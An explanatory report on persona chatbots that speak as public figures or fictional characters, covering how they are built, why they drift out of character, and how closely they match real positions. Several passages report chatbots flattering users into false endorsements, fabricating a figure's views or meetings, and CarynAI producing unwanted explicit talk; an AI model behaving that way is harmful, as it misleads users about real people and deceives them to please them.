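# Chatbots that speak as public figures or fictional characters, and their effects on users' beliefs

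## What is a persona chatbot, and which beliefs could it change?

A persona chatbot is a program that answers users in the voice of a named real person or a fictional character. A user types a question to John Lennon, a serving politician or the hero of a video game, and the program replies in the first person as that figure. Enthusiasts and researchers were building such programs by the late 1990s. These chatbots reached a mass audience after 2022, when companies began to build them on large language models, and millions of people now talk to them every month.

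A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or word fragment. It writes a reply by repeatedly picking a likely next fragment and adding it to the text so far. Developers train the model further on examples of good conversation, which is why it answers a question instead of continuing it. Unless a developer adds a search step, the model doesn't look up what a particular person thinks. If the text before the reply names a senator as the speaker, the model produces words that plausibly follow, which may not match the senator's record.

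Researchers often use the word "persona" more loosely. *A Survey of Personality, Persona, and Profile in Conversational Agents and Chatbots* (Sutcliffe, 2024) cites a definition of a persona as a fictional character who may have a name, an age, a job and a backstory. The survey treats "persona", "personality" and "profile" as interchangeable because authors switch between them, sometimes from one paragraph to the next. By that usage, any customer-service bot with a name and a cheerful manner has a persona. Questions about belief need a narrower definition. The survey's separate class of "historical personas", bots that impersonate famous people such as Frédéric Chopin or Sigmund Freud, comes close. These bots are defined by a real person, so they can be inaccurate in a way that a bot with a few invented traits hardly can. A Freud bot, for example, can contradict what Freud wrote.

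A persona chatbot differs from a general assistant with a friendly manner because it speaks as a particular person or character, the imitated figure. ChatGPT may be warm or funny, but by default it speaks for nobody else, so trusting its answer doesn't give a user any belief, true or false, about a third party's opinions. Anyone can turn a general assistant into a persona chatbot for the length of a conversation by asking it to answer as Napoleon. People played with ChatGPT from its first weeks. Ronagh Nikghalb and Cheng (2025), in *Interrogating AI*, read 372 posts that users of Reddit's ChatGPT forum had written up to 9 January 2023, and classed 201 of them (54%) as being about play. Imitation was one of the six kinds of play they identified. They chose Reddit partly because its users like to play, so the share is probably lower among users in general.

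A persona chatbot writes a new answer for each user, often in private, and other people may never see it. A deepfake video, in which software shows a real person saying things they never said, involves no dialogue. Every viewer sees the same clip, and the person shown can find it and rebut it.

In a similar practice, social scientists ask language models to fill in questionnaires as, say, a retired farmer in Iowa, hoping to estimate how real farmers would answer. Accuracy matters there too, but the answers go into a dataset rather than to a user whose beliefs could change.

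### How the cases differ

Most persona chatbots can be classified by whether the figure is living, dead or fictional, whether the person consented, whether anyone tells the user that a machine is answering, and who made the chatbot.

A living public figure can object to a chatbot's false answer. They can also change position, which can make a chatbot that was accurate last year wrong today. John Lennon can do neither, and his interviews are the whole record, so a Lennon chatbot can only extrapolate about anything that happened after 1980. A Sherlock Holmes chatbot has no real person to misquote, but its answers can contradict the stories.

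An authorised chatbot, one that the imitated person has made or approved, can still say things that the person rejects. In May 2023 the Snapchat influencer Caryn Marjorie launched CarynAI, a chatbot of herself that followers could talk to as a "virtual girlfriend" for a dollar a minute. Within days she was telling reporters that it had gone rogue and that she was working around the clock to stop its sexually explicit talk. The same can happen with a politician's chatbot, such as AI Mark, which speaks as the British MP Mark Sewards, or PMX AI, which speaks as Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim.

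TrumporBiden2024, a satirical stream on the video site Twitch, drew press attention in June 2023 with an endless, profane debate between artificial versions of Donald Trump and Joe Biden. Software generated the voices and faces in real time. The two figures also replied to viewers' typed comments, mostly with insults, which makes the stream a persona chatbot as well as a deepfake. It is an easy case for disclosure, because its makers presented it as satire and few viewers can have mistaken it for the two men. Disclosure covers both the fact that a machine is speaking and the fact that the imitated person did not write the words. A label that says only "AI" conveys just the first, so a user may know that a machine is talking and still suppose that the senator's staff wrote its answers.

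Marjorie launched CarynAI for her own business, and a company called The Singularity Group made TrumporBiden2024. On Character.ai, a service for creating and talking to characters, the maker is usually another user, who writes a description and a greeting and publishes the character for everyone. In a January 2026 complaint against the company, the Kentucky Attorney General lists celebrity personas and fictional media characters among its chatbots. Responsibility for a Character.ai chatbot is split between the user who wrote the character and the company that runs the model generating its words, and the person whose name it uses may not know that it exists.

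### From pattern matching to Character.ai

Chatbots had personalities almost from the start. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966, played a psychoanalyst, and PARRY, in the 1970s, played a paranoid person. Sutcliffe recounts that both worked by pattern matching. The programmer writes a list of patterns, each with a reply. When the user's sentence matches a pattern, for example by containing the words "my mother", the program returns that pattern's reply, perhaps with some of the user's words inserted. A later system, ALICE, let people write these patterns and replies in a standard format, AIML, which made it practical to build many bots on one engine.

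Chatbots that imitated named people followed. In 1997 Triumph PC Online, a firm in Washington, D.C., began work on a John Lennon chatbot that used ALICE's code. It was one of several programs the firm marketed as "Persona-Bots". A reviewer who tried it in 2003 thought the impersonation lifelike but still some way from a conversation with a real person. Others built the Freud and Chopin bots in Sutcliffe's survey, and in the early 2000s a European research project made an animated Hans Christian Andersen who talked with children about his life and fairy tales. These programs were narrow, but where a person had written the replies in advance, a careful maker could check each one against the historical record before anyone saw it, which is not possible with their successors.

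Neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, removed that possibility. Sutcliffe dates the first neural-network paper on chatbot personality to 2016. Researchers then assembled text from which a program could learn a way of speaking. One dataset held 69,565 turns of dialogue by 13 characters from the television comedies *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*. Another, Persona-Chat, started from descriptions of characters instead of their existing dialogue. Paid participants described 1,155 invented people in five short sentences each (an artist with four children and a new cat, for instance), then held nearly 11,000 conversations in those roles.

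Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, founded Character.ai in November 2021. They opened a test version to the public on 16 September 2022, about two and a half months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Users no longer needed programming skill to make a persona chatbot. They described a character, wrote its opening line and rated its replies. One study later collected 2.1 million greetings from characters that users had published. By January 2024 the site had about 3.5 million visitors a day.

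It is unclear how many people use Character.ai now. The best figure comes from a sworn declaration that its chief executive, Colin Adams, filed in a bankruptcy court in October 2026. According to Rijo's *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (2026), Adams reported about 12 million monthly active users worldwide, who spend an average of about 120 minutes a day on the service. Another filing in the case lists about 163 million current and past users. Rijo notes that the declaration leaves it unclear whether the monthly figure and the two-hour average date from before or after the company barred under-18s from open-ended chats, a process that began in October 2025. The company was also looking for a buyer, so it had some reason to make its users look as engaged as possible.

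In January 2026, the Kentucky Attorney General put Character.AI's monthly active users at more than 20 million. The press reported a figure of 21 million in December 2026, but The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) gives this as the approximate number of American accounts whose chat histories were at stake in the sale, including more than 2 million belonging to minors. Some of these accounts may have been idle for years, so the figure doesn't measure monthly use.

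Character.ai sought bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026, and its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). The service has not closed. The company named a buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The buyer intends to keep the platform running and to preserve adult users' characters and chat histories, but it would not receive the accounts of under-18s. Disney would pay $20 million for other assets, including a non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property and certain claims the company holds, but would not acquire the app. Both deals need a judge's approval, and a hearing is set for 7 and 8 December 2026.

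### Three objects of belief

Suppose a woman who rents a flat opens a chatbot that another user has made to speak as her senator. She asks why rents in her city keep rising. The chatbot replies, in the senator's brisk manner, that too many homes stand empty as investments and that a tax on vacant homes would push owners to rent them out. It adds, "I intend to vote for it." The real senator publicly opposes the tax.

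The renter may support the tax by the end of the conversation. That is a belief about the issue, which is what most persuasion research measures. Researchers ask people how strongly they support a policy, let some of them talk to a chatbot, and then ask everyone again. The persuasion effect is the average difference between the change in people who talked to the chatbot and the change in a control group who had no such conversation.

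She may also come away thinking that the senator supports the tax. This belief about the imitated figure is an example of attribution, a user's belief that a statement comes from a particular person or reflects that person's views. In this case the belief is false, as the senator's public statements show. The user's own opinion of the tax can't be shown false in the same way, because reasonable people disagree about housing policy and the argument about empty homes may be good whoever makes it.

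Or she may conclude that the senator's office built the chatbot, or at least approved it, when in fact a stranger built it. This is a belief about the chatbot itself, as are her beliefs about whether a human is typing, where the answers come from and, in longer relationships, whether the program understands her or cares about her.

Any of these beliefs can change without the others. A renter who knows that a stranger made the chatbot as a joke may still find its argument convincing. Another, who detests the senator, may believe the supposed endorsement and turn against the tax because of it. A third may believe that the senator's office approved the chatbot, but remember the senator's actual position and decide that the chatbot is mistaken.

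The distinction also matters for remedies. Suppose the maker improves the chatbot's fidelity, meaning how closely its answers match what the imitated figure said or would be expected to say, so that it now argues against the tax. The renter's belief about the senator becomes true, but her view of the tax may shift as far as before, in the other direction. She may also become more convinced that the senator's office is behind the chatbot, because its answers match the senator's views. A notice that she is talking to a machine would correct part of what she believes about the chatbot and might leave the rest unchanged.

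With fictional characters, users' beliefs about the chatbot itself matter more than their beliefs about what the character would think. Misjudging Sherlock Holmes's view of a vacancy tax does little harm. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off* that popular characters on Character.ai included stock figures such as "Cold Mafia Husband", and that users often treated the chatbots as friends, therapists and mentors and told them their secrets. Someone who confides in a character in this way may know that it is invented and still believe that something is listening.

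## How is a language model made to speak as someone?

Most persona chatbots are ordinary language models that are given a description of a person or character before the conversation starts. Every method of building a persona changes either the text that the model continues or the numbers inside the model that determine how it continues any text. The exception is voice cloning, which changes only the sound.

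### How a description changes the continuation

A language model writes one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, choosing each according to probabilities that it computes from the text so far. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) explains that a developer needs to add little to turn this into a conversation. The developer starts the text with a passage that the user never sees. This passage introduces a dialogue, describes one of the speakers and gives a few sample exchanges, set out like a play script with each speaker's name and a colon. A program then alternates the user's messages with the model's output, and the model continues the script whenever it is the described speaker's turn.

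The description matters because the training text is full of people whose words fit what the surrounding text reveals about them. Transcripts headed with a senator's name contain that senator's positions, and a novel that introduces a gruff sea captain gives him gruff lines. A model can't predict such text well without using the description. For example, if the text so far introduces a free-market economist and ends with "The best way to bring rents down is to", "build" is a likely next word. If it introduces an organiser from a tenants' union instead, "cap" becomes more likely, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

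### Ways to build a persona

Today the hidden passage is usually a system prompt, text given to the model before the conversation that tells it how to behave. One line can be enough, and the developer can rewrite it in a minute. Researchers used prompting to have a model answer questions from the BBC debate programme *Question Time* in the panellists' names. A short prompt supplies almost no information about the figure, so the answers depend on what the model learned in training. The model will have learned a great deal about Sherlock Holmes but may have learned almost nothing about a first-term councillor, in which case it will say whatever a councillor of that party might plausibly say.

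The form of the description also matters. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) compared simulated people with human survey data and found that narrative descriptions of a life worked far better than bare instructions. The improvement appeared in group-level statistics, so it is weak evidence about how well a model imitates one named person.

Developers can add example dialogue to the prompt. Sutcliffe distinguishes explicit ways of specifying a personality, such as a list of traits or facts, from implicit ones, where the personality has to be inferred from things the person has said. Examples show features that are hard to list, such as the length of the figure's sentences or how quickly he turns to insults. They can also lead to parody, because a catchphrase that appears in three out of five examples will probably turn up in most of the answers. Examples about one subject, such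 as football, also give the model little guidance on another, such as tax.

Retrieval means looking up passages in a stored collection and adding them to the model's input before it answers. The developer cuts the figure's speeches, books and interviews into short passages, and software converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software converts the user's question in the same way and selects the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. The model can then use the figure's actual words, including words too recent or too obscure for it to have learned in training, and the developer can show users the source. But the search ranks passages by their similarity to the question, so a speech from 2009 may rank above a 2024 statement that reverses it. A passage in which the figure quotes an opponent can also look like the figure's own opinion. If the figure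 never addressed the question, the search still returns the nearest passage, however irrelevant, unless the developer sets a cut-off.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on chosen examples, such as one person's speeches. It adjusts the model's internal numbers to make those examples more probable, and the effect lasts without taking up any of the input. Fine-tuning works better for style than for facts. A fine-tuned model may have a politician's cadence but still get the date of a vote wrong, and correcting such an error takes another round of training.

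Training can also change more about a model than the developer intended. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes several relevant experiments. In one, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer unrelated questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, giving the number of American states as 38. Marks and his co-authors, who work at the AI company Anthropic, think that training on an example makes a model more like the sort of speaker who would have produced it. By that reasoning, a politician's chatbot trained only on rally speeches should be expected to answer a question about bin collections in the style of a rally speech. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model answered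 in German, though it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. What other people write about a figure can therefore shape a chatbot's imitation, just as the figure's own words can.

A cloned voice can be added to any of these methods. Speech software uses recordings of a person to turn finished text into audio that sounds like them, as the makers of AI Mark did with the MP Mark Sewards. The software doesn't change the words, so if the model invents a vote, the listener hears it in the MP's voice. The software can also add errors, such as a firm tone where the real person would hesitate.

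### Role-play, and a formula for it

Shanahan and colleagues proposed describing such chatbots as playing a role, to avoid treating them as people. On their account, the prompt describes a character, and the model produces what someone fitting that description might say. As the conversation continues, it adds to or overrides the description and so changes the role. A user can therefore lead the chatbot, on purpose or by accident, into a role its designers never intended.

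They then qualify the comparison with an actor. An actor studies one part in advance, while a language model doesn't settle on a single character. Many characters are consistent with the text so far, and each new line rules some out. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. If a user asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it for a while and then gives up, it will name something that fits all its answers. If the software generates that last reply again, it will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well, because it never chose one at the start. Similarly, an invented schoolteacher whose description doesn't mention brothers or sisters has no particular number of them until the chatbot states one. Later replies will then tend to agree with that number because it is part of the text.

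A formula makes the idea more exact:

P(next word | text) = Σₛ P(next word | text, speaker *s*) × P(speaker *s* | text)

For each possible speaker, take the probability that this speaker would say the word next. Multiply it by the speaker's weight, which is the probability that this is who is talking, given the text so far. Then add up the results for all the speakers. The weights follow Bayes' rule:

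P(speaker *s* | text) ∝ P(text | speaker *s*) × P(speaker *s*)

So a speaker's weight depends on how probable that speaker was before any text appeared, and on how well the text fits that speaker. Shanahan and colleagues describe this idea only in words. The formula comes from an earlier paper, *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), in which Xie, Liang and colleagues used it to explain how a model picks up a task from a few examples. They averaged over "concepts", such as the usual format of a Wikipedia biography, whereas the version above averages over speakers.

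In this example, which uses invented numbers, a system prompt tells a chatbot to answer as Sherlock Holmes, and the only possible speakers are Holmes and the model's default assistant. After the prompt, Holmes has a weight of 0.8 and the assistant 0.2. The user then types, "Give me a spreadsheet formula that adds up column B." The example assumes that this message is 16 times as likely in a conversation with the assistant as in one with Holmes.

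| | Holmes | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Weight before the message | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Relative likelihood of the message | 1 | 16 |
| Product | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Weight after the message (product ÷ 4.0) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Chance of opening a reply with "Certainly" | 5% | 50% |

Before the message, the chance that a reply would open with "Certainly" was 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50%, or 14%. Afterwards it is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 50%, or 41%. For simplicity, the example assumes that each speaker's chance of opening with the word stays the same. The user never asked the chatbot to drop the role. Once the chatbot replies in the assistant's manner, that reply becomes part of the text and further evidence for the assistant. A message about a client on the stairs with mud on his boots would shift the weights back towards Holmes.

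All this is a model of the network's behaviour. It doesn't imply that the network contains a list of speakers with a weight beside each name, and Shanahan and colleagues expressly take no position on what is inside. *R²A* (2026) uses a similar formula to separate choosing a persona from performing it, and also notes that a network need not have separate parts for the two. This distinction still helps in finding faults. For example, a chatbot may give nearly all the weight to the right senator and still get her record wrong because the model never learned it.

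In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula's predictions using two hypotheses, that the model is answering as a given persona or that it isn't. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, up to 128 example exchanges in which the answers fitted a persona such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. Each exchange contained a statement and a yes-or-no answer to whether the speaker would say it. As the number of examples grew, the share of the model's answers that fitted the persona rose slowly at first, then quickly, then levelled off, as the formula predicts. On data held back from the fitting, the predictions and the model's behaviour had a correlation of 0.98, averaged over five personas.

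That is a very close fit, but the task was favourable. The researchers fitted four adjustable numbers to averaged answers, and every answer was a yes or a no. They also had to assume that each further example counts for a little less than the one before, which they based on earlier observations of language models. Free conversation with a simulated prime minister is very different from this task.

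*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) provides weaker evidence. G. had a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, answer a question about looking at the stars as a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant. G. then fed each answer back to the model under an ordinary assistant prompt and measured how improbable the model rated each successive token. Over the first 20 tokens, this average "surprise" was two to three times as high as under the matching role prompt, but the gap had narrowed by token 80. This pattern could arise because the model shifted weight from the assistant to the character, or merely because it picked up the topic and vocabulary as it read. G. calls the first interpretation speculative.

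### Why persona chatbots fall out of character

Shanahan and colleagues wrote about models that had only been through their first training on raw text, and thought it unclear how well the role-play account would hold after later training. Commercial chatbots get a lot of later training, most of it meant to produce a helpful, polite assistant. Marks and his two co-authors defend the persona selection model, in which early training gives a language model a distribution of possible characters, and later training shifts that distribution heavily towards one of them, the Assistant. Context can still bring out the others. Marks and his co-authors are unsure how complete this explanation is.

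In the formula, the Assistant starts every conversation with a large weight, which a persona prompt has to overcome. This would explain some common lapses in character, such as when a chatbot playing a pirate offers five numbered tips, or one playing a politician known for her temper sets out both sides of a question and asks whether she can help with anything else.

Agreement with the user has a similar explanation. The user's messages are part of the text, so they also affect which speaker fits it. If someone writes ten warm messages to a senator's chatbot in praise of a tax on vacant homes, a speaker who shares the enthusiasm may come to fit the conversation better than one who opposes the tax. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) suggests that sycophancy, a model's tendency to say what the user would like to hear, may add to the loss of character, because training rewards socially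 desirable replies. If so, a user who argues long enough may get the senator's chatbot to endorse a tax that the senator opposes, and may leave with a false belief about her that the user's own messages produced.

Researchers call a model's gradual loss of its assigned role "persona drift." *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment that found significant drift within eight rounds when the model Llama 2 70B talked to itself. The experimenters suspected that the cause was the network's attention mechanism, which determines how much each earlier piece of text influences the next word. As a conversation grows, the system prompt becomes a smaller share of that text. The formula also gives reason to expect drift, because each new message adds evidence about the speaker while the prompt's contribution stays the same size.

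Drift is difficult to measure because asking a chatbot about its character in the middle of a conversation may remind it of the character. *SPASM* (2026) avoids this by asking a fixed set of questions about the persona in a separate copy of the conversation before each turn. Software converts the answers into lists of numbers and measures how far these are from the numbers for the answers given at the start. The method relies on the numbers hardly changing when an answer is reworded but its meaning stays the same.

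*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test of long conversations. The researchers gave seven models the roles of eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000, the vampire Lestat and Gaston from *Beauty and the Beast*, and ran dialogues of more than 100 rounds. Half the dialogues were interviews about the character, with questions such as "What is your favorite book or author?" The other half used requests real people had made to chatbots, such as for a shortbread recipe or a plan for a four-day trip to Lyon. The researchers inserted test questions at ten points in each dialogue. Another model scored most of the results, and it agreed reasonably well with a human who checked 250 of its ratings (a kappa of 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

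Fidelity to the character fell as both kinds of dialogue went on, and it fell faster when the user asked for practical help. The models showed less of the character's knowledge and style, and they mentioned being an AI more often. Even the longest dialogues fitted comfortably within the amount of text each model can take in, so running out of room doesn't explain the decline.

The models playing characters came to behave more like the same models with no persona, rather than becoming erratic. On personality questionnaires, their answers moved away from the character's profile and towards the default assistant's. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also searched for word patterns that set the characters' replies apart from the assistant's, such as Gaston's "Magnificent". By the last round, they found 41% fewer of these patterns. The larger models lost less of their characters, but even the largest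 lost a measurable amount.

The same experiment found that models with a persona followed instructions less well than models without one. In the interviews, this gap closed as the models drifted out of character. A developer who wants a chatbot to stay in character as Holmes and also be good at spreadsheets therefore has two conflicting goals.

Few people talk to a general assistant for 100 rounds. These dialogues were longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a large public collection of conversations with chatbots. Character.ai's users, who reportedly average about two hours a day on the service, are more likely to reach 100 rounds. But the users in the experiment were scripted. A real fan might have noticed the change and told Lestat to behave like himself, but the scripted users never did.

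### What researchers find inside the network

If a model's behaviour looks like a mixture of characters, its internal workings may carry some trace of them. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for such traces in three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote prompts for 275 roles, such as consultant, tutor, ghost and hive, and collected 1,200 answers for each role to the same set of questions. While a model writes, its network computes long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers discarded answers in which the model had not taken on the role, then averaged the activations over the rest. This gave each role a position in a space with thousands of dimensions.

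Between 4 and 19 of those dimensions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation between roles. The most important dimension was nearly the same in all three models. It ran from roles such as consultant, reviewer and evaluator at one end to bards, ghosts and tricksters at the other. The default assistant lay almost at the consultant end. The team also ran Gemma's answers through the version of Gemma that had not yet been trained as an assistant and found nearly the same dimensions, so the later training seems to have placed the assistant on a scale that already existed.

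The researchers also changed the activations directly, which is better evidence that the scale affects behaviour. When they told Qwen that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it replied that it was a language model developed by Alibaba. When they pushed its activations away from the Assistant's end of the scale, it said that it had been born in São Paulo. A prompt that names an occupation may therefore produce an assistant with some professional knowledge, and a stronger intervention is needed to make the model speak as a person with a birthplace. When pushed further still, Llama and Gemma tended to write mystical, theatrical prose whatever their role.

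Lu and colleagues then followed the models through conversations of up to 15 turns, with another AI model playing the user and no persona prompt. The activations stayed near the Assistant end of the scale in conversations about coding and writing, but moved well away from it in conversations resembling therapy and in philosophical ones about the AI's own nature. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the scale, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. The averaging formula in its plain form weights old and new messages equally, so these results suggest that it understates the influence of the user's latest message.

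The formula is consistent with both long-conversation studies, although the fictional characters drifted towards the assistant and here the assistant drifted away from its usual character. Requests for recipes make it more likely that an assistant is speaking, while confessions of distress make it more likely that somebody else is. Neither team tested the combination most typical of companion apps, a character prompt together with weeks of emotional talk, and the formula alone doesn't predict which way such a chatbot would drift. Both studies used models from 2024 or 2025. Companies have since released much more capable ones, which may hold a role for longer, because larger models did better in the tests with fictional characters.

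These persona directions show that a network holds information that distinguishes roles, and that altering that information changes who seems to be talking. They don't show that the network computes the sum in the formula.

### Three versions of Sherlock Holmes

Suppose three developers each use a different method to build a Sherlock Holmes chatbot, and a user asks all three whether the police should use facial recognition cameras. Arthur Conan Doyle, who wrote four novels and 56 short stories about Holmes, died in 1930 and wrote nothing on the subject. The answers below are expected from each method, not taken from a test.

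One developer uses only a system prompt: "You are Sherlock Holmes. Stay in character." The model then bases Holmes on everything in its training text that mentions him, including films, fan fiction and a television series set in present-day London. He may say "Elementary, my dear Watson", a line that appears nowhere in Doyle's stories. Few of these sources discuss the regulation of cameras, so if a user asks about it, Holmes's opinion is likely to come from the model's habits as an assistant. He will use Victorian language, but he will weigh public safety against privacy and recommend proper oversight, as the assistant would.

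A Sherlock Holmes chatbot can also retrieve passages from the sixty stories and add them to the model's input, so its opinions can depend on which passage the search ranks highest. If a user asks about police facial-recognition cameras, the search might return "The Adventure of the Norwood Builder", in which Inspector Lestrade takes a bloody thumb-mark as proof of guilt and Holmes shows that the real culprit planted it. With that passage in the input, the chatbot will probably warn against trusting a machine's match. But the search might instead return the scene in *The Hound of the Baskervilles* where Holmes spots a villain's likeness to a family portrait and boasts of his trained eye for faces. The chatbot could then easily approve of the cameras.

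The third developer fine-tunes a model on every line that Holmes speaks in the stories. This version should imitate his speech best, including his abruptness and sudden deductions. It may also respond as if it were living in Holmes's time, as the model trained on old bird names did, and discuss the camera as if it were a glass plate on a tripod. It might support its view with an invented case. Watson often mentions cases that he never narrates, so an invented one would sound authentic, and only someone who searched the stories would discover that it was made up. Holmes never had a voice to clone, so the developer would have to use an actor's.

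Holmes has no opinion of the cameras, so none of the three can get it right. A reader can check whether an answer contradicts the stories and whether the passages it relies on exist. Retrieval makes these checks easiest, because the developer can display the page about the thumb-mark next to the reply. The page is genuine, but it is about a forged print in a builder's house, and a user could easily think Doyle wrote the opinion about cameras too.

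## How closely do the answers match what the figure said or thought?

A chatbot can imitate Sherlock Holmes's voice and still describe a case he never took, so a single score for fidelity would give users very little information. Researchers can compare a chatbot's style, facts and stated positions with what is on record about the figure. They have nothing to compare an answer with when a user asks about something the figure never addressed, which happens often.

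A chatbot matches a figure's style when it reproduces their vocabulary, rhythm and tone. In the usual test, people or software try to tell real passages from generated ones. A chatbot can pass while getting every fact wrong, and it may also miss the figure's personality. *PersonaArena* (2026), which reviews earlier benchmarks, cites an experiment that gave chatbots psychological interviews and found that copying a character's language was not enough to reproduce the personality.

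To check facts, researchers usually split an answer into individual claims, look each one up in a reference text such as a film script, and report the share that the text supports. A true claim counts as an error if the reference text omits it. Answers from dead figures are also harder to check, because a faithful Charles Darwin chatbot would get some modern biology wrong. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) therefore includes test statements that people believed in the figure's own time, about 1882 for Darwin.

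A chatbot's answers about a figure's stated positions come from speeches, votes and interviews, which can conflict. A senator may attack a bill in her home state and then vote for it in Washington because her party leaders insist. A chatbot that predicts her vote has matched what she did, but not necessarily what she thinks.

If the figure never addressed a question, researchers have no real answer to compare with the chatbot's. They can ask biographers what the person would have said, but that measures agreement with biographers, who may disagree among themselves. A chatbot that does well on the other three kinds of fidelity may still get these answers wrong, since real people surprise those who know them well. A living politician, unlike Darwin, sometimes addresses the question later. If a model finished its training before a parliament voted on a bill, researchers can have it predict each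 member's vote and then compare the predictions with the actual votes.

### Votes as an answer key

In engineering, a "digital twin" is a computer model of a machine, updated with data from the machine and used to predict its behavior. Helm, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress*, tried to build a digital twin of every member of Congress. They collected more than 3 million posts and reposts from members' official accounts on X, going back to 2011, and add new ones daily.

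Their test of style used Llama 3 8B, a small open model. For each of 100 randomly chosen members, the researchers gave the model the first 20 characters of 100 real posts and had it write the rest. They then used a simple classifier to try to distinguish the completed posts from 100 other real posts. The classifier was most accurate when the model had only a general assistant prompt, less accurate when the prompt named the member, and least accurate when the model was also given one of the member's earlier posts on a similar subject.

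Helm and colleagues are generous in calling the generated posts largely indistinguishable from real ones. As a control, they measured how well the classifier could separate two batches of real posts by the same member. Generated posts were that hard to separate from real ones for only 16 of the 100 members. 63 members met a looser standard, which used the highest control score of any member as the threshold. The researchers also excluded cases where the model refused to write a post, for instance because it treated the request as one to defame somebody. Most members had no refusals, but one had 95 out of 100. The software also chose the earlier post for its similarity to the real post that the model was imitating, and a chatbot has no such post to match when a constituent asks it something new.

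The test against votes was indirect, because the simulated members never said how they would vote. For each of 13 bills, ChatGPT wrote 20 questions, such as whether the member supported a bill's Covid relief measures. Each simulated member answered every question 20 times. Software turned the answers into numbers and mapped the members, placing those who gave similar answers close together. The researchers then predicted each member's vote from the known votes of the members nearest to them on the map. The median accuracy was 0.87, compared with 0.62 for a map made from the members' retrieved posts alone.

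So the model added something to the posts it was given. But on some bills, including the American Rescue Plan of 2021, assuming that everyone votes with their party worked better than the map, though the map did better where many members voted against their party. Congress also passed the American Rescue Plan three years before Meta released the model, so its training data may have included the result. A lobbyist could use such a map to guess who might switch sides, but it is weak evidence that a simulated senator would correctly explain the real senator's position to a constituent.

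In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025) told four models to act as each of 710 members. They showed the models speeches from the debate, with names and parties removed, and asked them to vote for, vote against or abstain. The test covered 47 votes from 2024 and 27,770 individual decisions. For the main model, Llama 3.1 70B, the researchers chose votes held after its stated training cutoff.

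The models were scored with a weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For each kind of vote, it combines how often the model was right when it predicted that vote with what share of the real votes of that kind it identified. Common kinds of vote count for more. Since about 77% of the real votes were in favour, a program that always answered "for" would score 0.666. The best model scored 0.793.

The improvement is real but modest, and most of it came from including the party. In a smaller model, a member's name alone scored 0.681, the name and national party scored 0.722, and a full description scored 0.728. A chatbot with those inputs is largely imitating a typical member of the party. It will do worst with politicians who break with their colleagues, and those are the ones whose individual views a voter might most want to know.

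The models also did best on centre-left and liberal groups and worst on the far left and far right, and they hardly ever predicted an abstention correctly. With no persona at all, the larger Llama model backed all but four of the 47 proposals. When Kreutner and colleagues replaced the debate with speeches arguing the opposite case, simulated members from the far left and far right changed their votes much more than those from the centre. The new speeches also differed from the originals in length and style, so the arguments alone may not explain the changes. Still, the result suggests that a user could talk the chatbot of a far-left or far-right politician out of a position more easily than that of a centrist.

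Kreutner and colleagues found that when the models predicted a politician's position incorrectly, they could still argue for it plausibly using facts from the politician's life. A reader who sees true biographical details and a sensible argument has no reason to suspect that the conclusion is wrong.

### Asking Anakin Skywalker about Spock

Fictional characters are easier to check, because the script contains everything they did. *Mitigating Hallucination in Fictional Character Role-Play* (Sadeq, Xie and colleagues, 2024) used scripts to create 72,000 interview questions for more than 2,000 characters. Of these, 18,000 are meant to draw the character into somebody else's story. One asks Anakin Skywalker, of *Star Wars*, how his friendship with Spock influenced his decisions in the Clone Wars. Spock belongs to *Star Trek*, so the two have never met. An ordinary role-play chatbot described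 the friendship as if it were real.

When GPT-3.5 played the characters, the script supported 61% of the claims in its answers to these trick questions, compared with 76% for ordinary open-ended ones. Accuracy was also lower for more obscure characters. Sadeq and colleagues then added a program that splits a draft answer into claims and checks each one. It keeps a claim if retrieved passages of the script support it, or if the model confirms it often enough when asked several times. It then rewrites the answer without the other claims. This raised the share of supported claims to 72% for trick questions and 88% for open-ended ones. In the corrected answer, Anakin denied knowing Spock and credited his mentor, Obi-Wan Kenobi.

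A stricter version kept only claims found in the retrieved script. Human raters gave it 6.0 out of 7 for factual accuracy, up from 4.9 for the unchecked chatbot. But its score for speaking style fell from 5.2 to 4.3, since much of what makes a character sound alive can't be confirmed from a script.

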